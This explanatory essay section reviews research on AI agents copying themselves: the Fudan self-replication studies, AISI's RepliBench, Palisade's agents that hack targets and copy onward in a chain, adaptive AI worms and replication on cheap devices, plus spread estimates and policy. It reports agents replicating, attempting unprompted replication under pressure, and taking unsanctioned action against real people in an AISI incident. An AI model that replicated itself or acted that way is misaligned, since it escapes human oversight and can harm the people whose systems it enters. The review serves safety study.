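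The first successful replicators used all 32 bytes for copying. As they spread, the population could calculate fewer formulas, because these replicators had no room for calculation code and overwrote programs that had it. Later replicators used the Z80's block-copying instruction, which took only a few bytes and left the rest free for calculation. They took over even without rewards, because fewer mutations broke them, but they took over sooner with rewards.

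Populations that worked on a single hard formula in isolation consistently failed. They succeeded when 5 per cent of pairings could involve a program from any group, so that code for an easy formula could become the starting point for a harder one. Barricelli had done something similar when he swapped numbers between his rings. Such mixing helps populations that would otherwise get stuck, but the list of formulas is fixed at 32, and a population that could calculate them all would gain nothing more by learning another.

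## AI agents tested on copying themselves

A program in Tierra copies itself by following a fixed procedure, whereas an AI agent built on a large language model gets a general instruction such as "replicate yourself", works out the steps, and can try something else when one fails.

An agent's model is a file of numbers called weights, which its developers set by training. A model with 27 billion weights at two bytes each fills 54 gigabytes. The agent also needs a smaller program, called a harness or scaffold, which carries out the model's commands and returns the results. An agent has replicated only when its weights and harness are running on another computer, not just stored there, and the second agent can do whatever the first could.

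An agent's files, like those of other software, are their own description. A copy may also inherit its parent's instructions. If an agent rewrote those instructions before passing them on, the change would be heritable.

Models such as Claude and GPT run on their owners' servers. An agent using one of them could copy its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, but not the model itself. The copy would stop working as soon as the company cut off access. Researchers who want an agent to copy itself completely therefore use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

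### Four abilities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides replication into four abilities:

1. obtaining computing power, for example by renting it
2. obtaining the weights
3. starting the copy on the new computer
4. persisting there, despite restarts, unpaid bills and people trying to remove it

An agent can be good at one of these and unable to do another. Obtaining the weights is easy for an open-weight model, but a company's private model would have to get its weights out of the company. Persistence is the easiest to overlook, because a test usually ends when the copy answers its first message. For this reason, *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) puts replication and persistence on separate scales.

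### Copies on a prepared machine

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported the first well-known successes. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. Google and OpenAI had reported that their own, stronger models could complete only a few of the necessary steps. The Fudan team's harness differed mainly in making the model plan three steps ahead.

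In one failure, an agent flagged a possible conflict between two programs over the same connection and shut down the server running its own model, which ended the trial. In another, Llama started a dummy server and treated it as the one running its model.

The researchers also told each agent to instruct its copy to replicate. Both models managed this at least once, and so passed the "fertility test" that NASA's lunar factory team had proposed.

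In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues published a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They tested 32 models ten times each, and this time the copy had to run in a separate container, a walled-off part of a server that behaves like another computer. Eleven models succeeded at least once, though one passage in the paper gives nine. The best two succeeded in seven trials out of ten. A model with only 14 billion weights, small enough for a good home computer, succeeded in three. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

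Both papers begin with von Neumann's question of whether a machine can replicate itself. The agents usually began by exploring their own files to find out what they consisted of. This is closer to a design von Neumann had doubted, in which a machine copies itself by inspecting itself.

### What the researchers supplied

In the 2025 study, the agent received a passkey that gave it access to a container with a suitable processor. The agent's own folder held the model's weights and a script for starting it. The agent had to find these files, move them to the container and start the model there. This resembled the task of the Baltimore robot, which had to follow painted lines to fetch its treads.

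In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out that Pan's agents already had access to the target. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that Pan's study does not cover the full replication cycle.

Pan and colleagues addressed some of these objections. They modeled the passkey system on the one used by Google's cloud service, and kept it on a local network for ethical reasons. They deliberately left some necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agents had to notice what was missing. They also argued that their task was harder in one important way than the companies' tests, in which an agent installed a different, small model that, unlike a copy of the agent, could not go on to replicate.

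These results are good evidence about the third ability, starting the copy. They provide little evidence about the first, because being given a passkey in the instructions is not much like finding a computer and paying for it, and no evidence about the fourth.

### RepliBench

AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 to test the abilities separately. It has 20 families of tasks, such as buying computing power from a simplified cloud provider or passing banks' identity checks. Air and colleagues report that the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20.

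That score counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in only 7 per cent of attempts will score about 50 per cent. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable when a failed attempt has no consequences, but a bank may not allow that many at an identity check.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on a set of 11 RepliBench tasks, and two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weakest at starting copies and persisting.

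A real replicator would have to use all four abilities in sequence. If each worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 13 per cent of the time. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions, and warned that even a high score on its simplified tasks would not guarantee success.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence*, the October 2026 review, rates the case for autonomous replication "speculative" because it treats Pan's 2025 study and RepliBench as conflicting. Both sets of results can be right, because the tests differed. Pan's agents used a ready-made script to start copies on a machine they had been given, while AISI required more abilities and supplied less. The results are also old, since all the models involved date from 2025 or earlier.

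### Breaking in

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade tested agents without giving them a passkey, so the agents had to break into the target computer before copying a model to it. The researchers told the agents which computer to attack, and the targets were easy, each with one known type of weakness and no further defences.

Only the Qwen agents copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents could not copy their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The published rates leave out runs in which a model refused to take part, but the last column below counts those runs as failures.

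| Model running the agent | Model it copied | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

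Leaving out refusals makes sense for measuring ability, particularly with open-weight models, because users can remove the refusal training. For a company's model, refusals help protect people, so the last column is more useful.

In one run, the researchers used four rented computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one instruction to an agent on the first computer. It copied itself to the second, that copy made another on the third, and that one made another on the fourth, with nobody intervening. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it after the third copy.

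Long chains are much harder than single copies. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, on different targets. At these rates, an agent with one attempt at each copy would complete all three about once in a thousand tries. An agent that can keep trying would do better, and one running a model released since March presumably would too.

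Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a more practical version the following month in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). Their worm runs an open-weight model on the computers it has taken over and prepares a different attack for each new target. It spread across a test network of ordinary computers and smart devices.

### Fifteen television boxes

The newest study examines whether a replicator needs powerful processors. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in October that small models might be only months from replicating on devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

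The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, where it produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the copying cycle. It reached all eight devices in four out of five trials.

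At 0.39 tokens a second, a model writes about 18 words a minute. If making one copy takes 100,000 tokens, the writing alone takes three days, which fits the researchers' estimate that such a population would take days to double. After ten doublings, or a month, there would be 1,024 copies, and at 15 boxes each they would need 15,360 boxes.

Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments showed no self-replication or hacking, and that the researchers had set them up to succeed. He has a point, because the simulated devices accepted connections without a login and were too small to run GLM-5.2, so the model directing the copying stayed on a separate server. The slow model on the television boxes and the successful copier were different models in different experiments.

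Zhou and Freeman call their tests simplified. They forecast that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at the past rate. Such a model would supply what is now missing, but it would still have to work on real devices, many of which do require a login.

### Outside the tests

Researchers asked for all the copying described so far, so it doesn't show whether an agent would replicate without instructions. AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of 2025. However, Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under "operational pressures" when they had access to a cluster of computers.

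These findings are compatible, because copying can be a sensible way to do an assigned job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must keep an online service responsive, and a newer one in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service. Starting more copies is an obvious solution to both. MIT's voxel robots would also replicate to finish their work sooner. The danger is that the agent ignores a limit on how many copies it may start.

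Agents have acted outside their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the activity within about an hour of discovering it. The incident is evidence about containment more than about replication.

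The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. Palisade's results came out three months later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, lists autonomous replication among the early signs researchers should track. It also notes that people might release highly independent systems on purpose.

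### How far could copies spread?

Palisade simulated how copies would spread, using the success rates and copying times from its tests and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a result of 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Another twelve hours at the same growth rate would give 169 million. The Qwen model in the tests runs on two expensive processors, so that many copies would need 338 million processors, almost certainly far more than exist. Palisade presents the simulation as an upper limit.

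An AI agent can copy itself with little effort because its weights already exist, and sending 119 gigabytes over a fast connection takes about a quarter of an hour. Running the copy is harder, because the agent makes none of its own hardware. Processors are its vitamin parts, the components a replicator must get from outside, and it has to rent or steal them.

A copy that rents its processor needs an income. Suppose a suitable processor costs $2 an hour, or about $1,460 a month. A copy that earns less than this cannot keep running. One that earns $2,920 can pay for a second copy, so the population doubles every month as long as every copy earns that much. After ten months, 1,024 copies would together have to earn about $3 million a month to double again, probably by offering much the same services to the same customers. Each would also need accounts that banks and cloud companies do not close.

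Guan and colleagues point out that a worm running on stolen computing power costs the attacker nothing for each new infection. Its spread then depends on how many poorly defended computers have good processors, and on whether their owners notice that the machines are busy. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence says that the largest models currently need too many resources to spread this way. He worries more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

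Large transfers are also easy to notice on a monitored network. AISI discovered its July incident because its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. That supports the sceptics, but a government security institute monitors its network much more closely than most people monitor a television box. Smaller models would also be easier to hide, because they can run on cheaper hardware and their weights take less time to send.

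The copies could be harder to remove than the Morris worm, which administrators beat by correcting a few faults. An agent that looks for a different weakness in each computer does not depend on one fault, even though every copy has the same weights. Air and colleagues stress that defenders would have to disable every copy, and copies in four countries fall under four legal systems.

Defenders can also use agents to find and repair weaknesses before they are exploited, and they control most of the powerful processors. A population of large models therefore seems likely to be limited fairly early by hardware, money or detection. The case for lasting spread is stronger for small models on neglected devices, but so far it combines separate experiments with a forecast.

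### Rules that name replication

The Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California, are voluntary and do not prohibit replication. Principle 22 calls for strict safety and control measures on AI systems designed to improve or replicate themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. Pan and colleagues describe the principles as warning that these abilities would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity, which is much stronger than the wording of principle 22.

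A group of Chinese and Western scientists went further in Beijing in March 2024. One of their "red lines" is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Pan's 2024 title refers to red lines of this kind. The Beijing line concerns what a system is able to do, so an agent that needs no help after being told to copy itself already has most of the prohibited ability, even if the researchers approved every copy by asking for it.

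Anthropic and OpenAI have given self-replication less weight in their safety rules, according to Air and colleagues. Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released. Over roughly the same period, success in Palisade's test rose from 6 per cent to 81 per cent. A laboratory could argue that its limits on hacking ability would apply to the same models, but this is true only if those limits cover what happens after the break-in.

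The recitals of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which are explanatory passages before the binding articles, mention models that copy themselves. The articles require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but do not mention replication. Ordinary computer-crime law, under which a court convicted Morris, covers people who release a worm, whether or not it contains a language model.

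Rules for developers work best while the developer still controls a model's weights. Anthropic or OpenAI can take a model off its servers, but Alibaba cannot recall the copies of Qwen that people have already downloaded.
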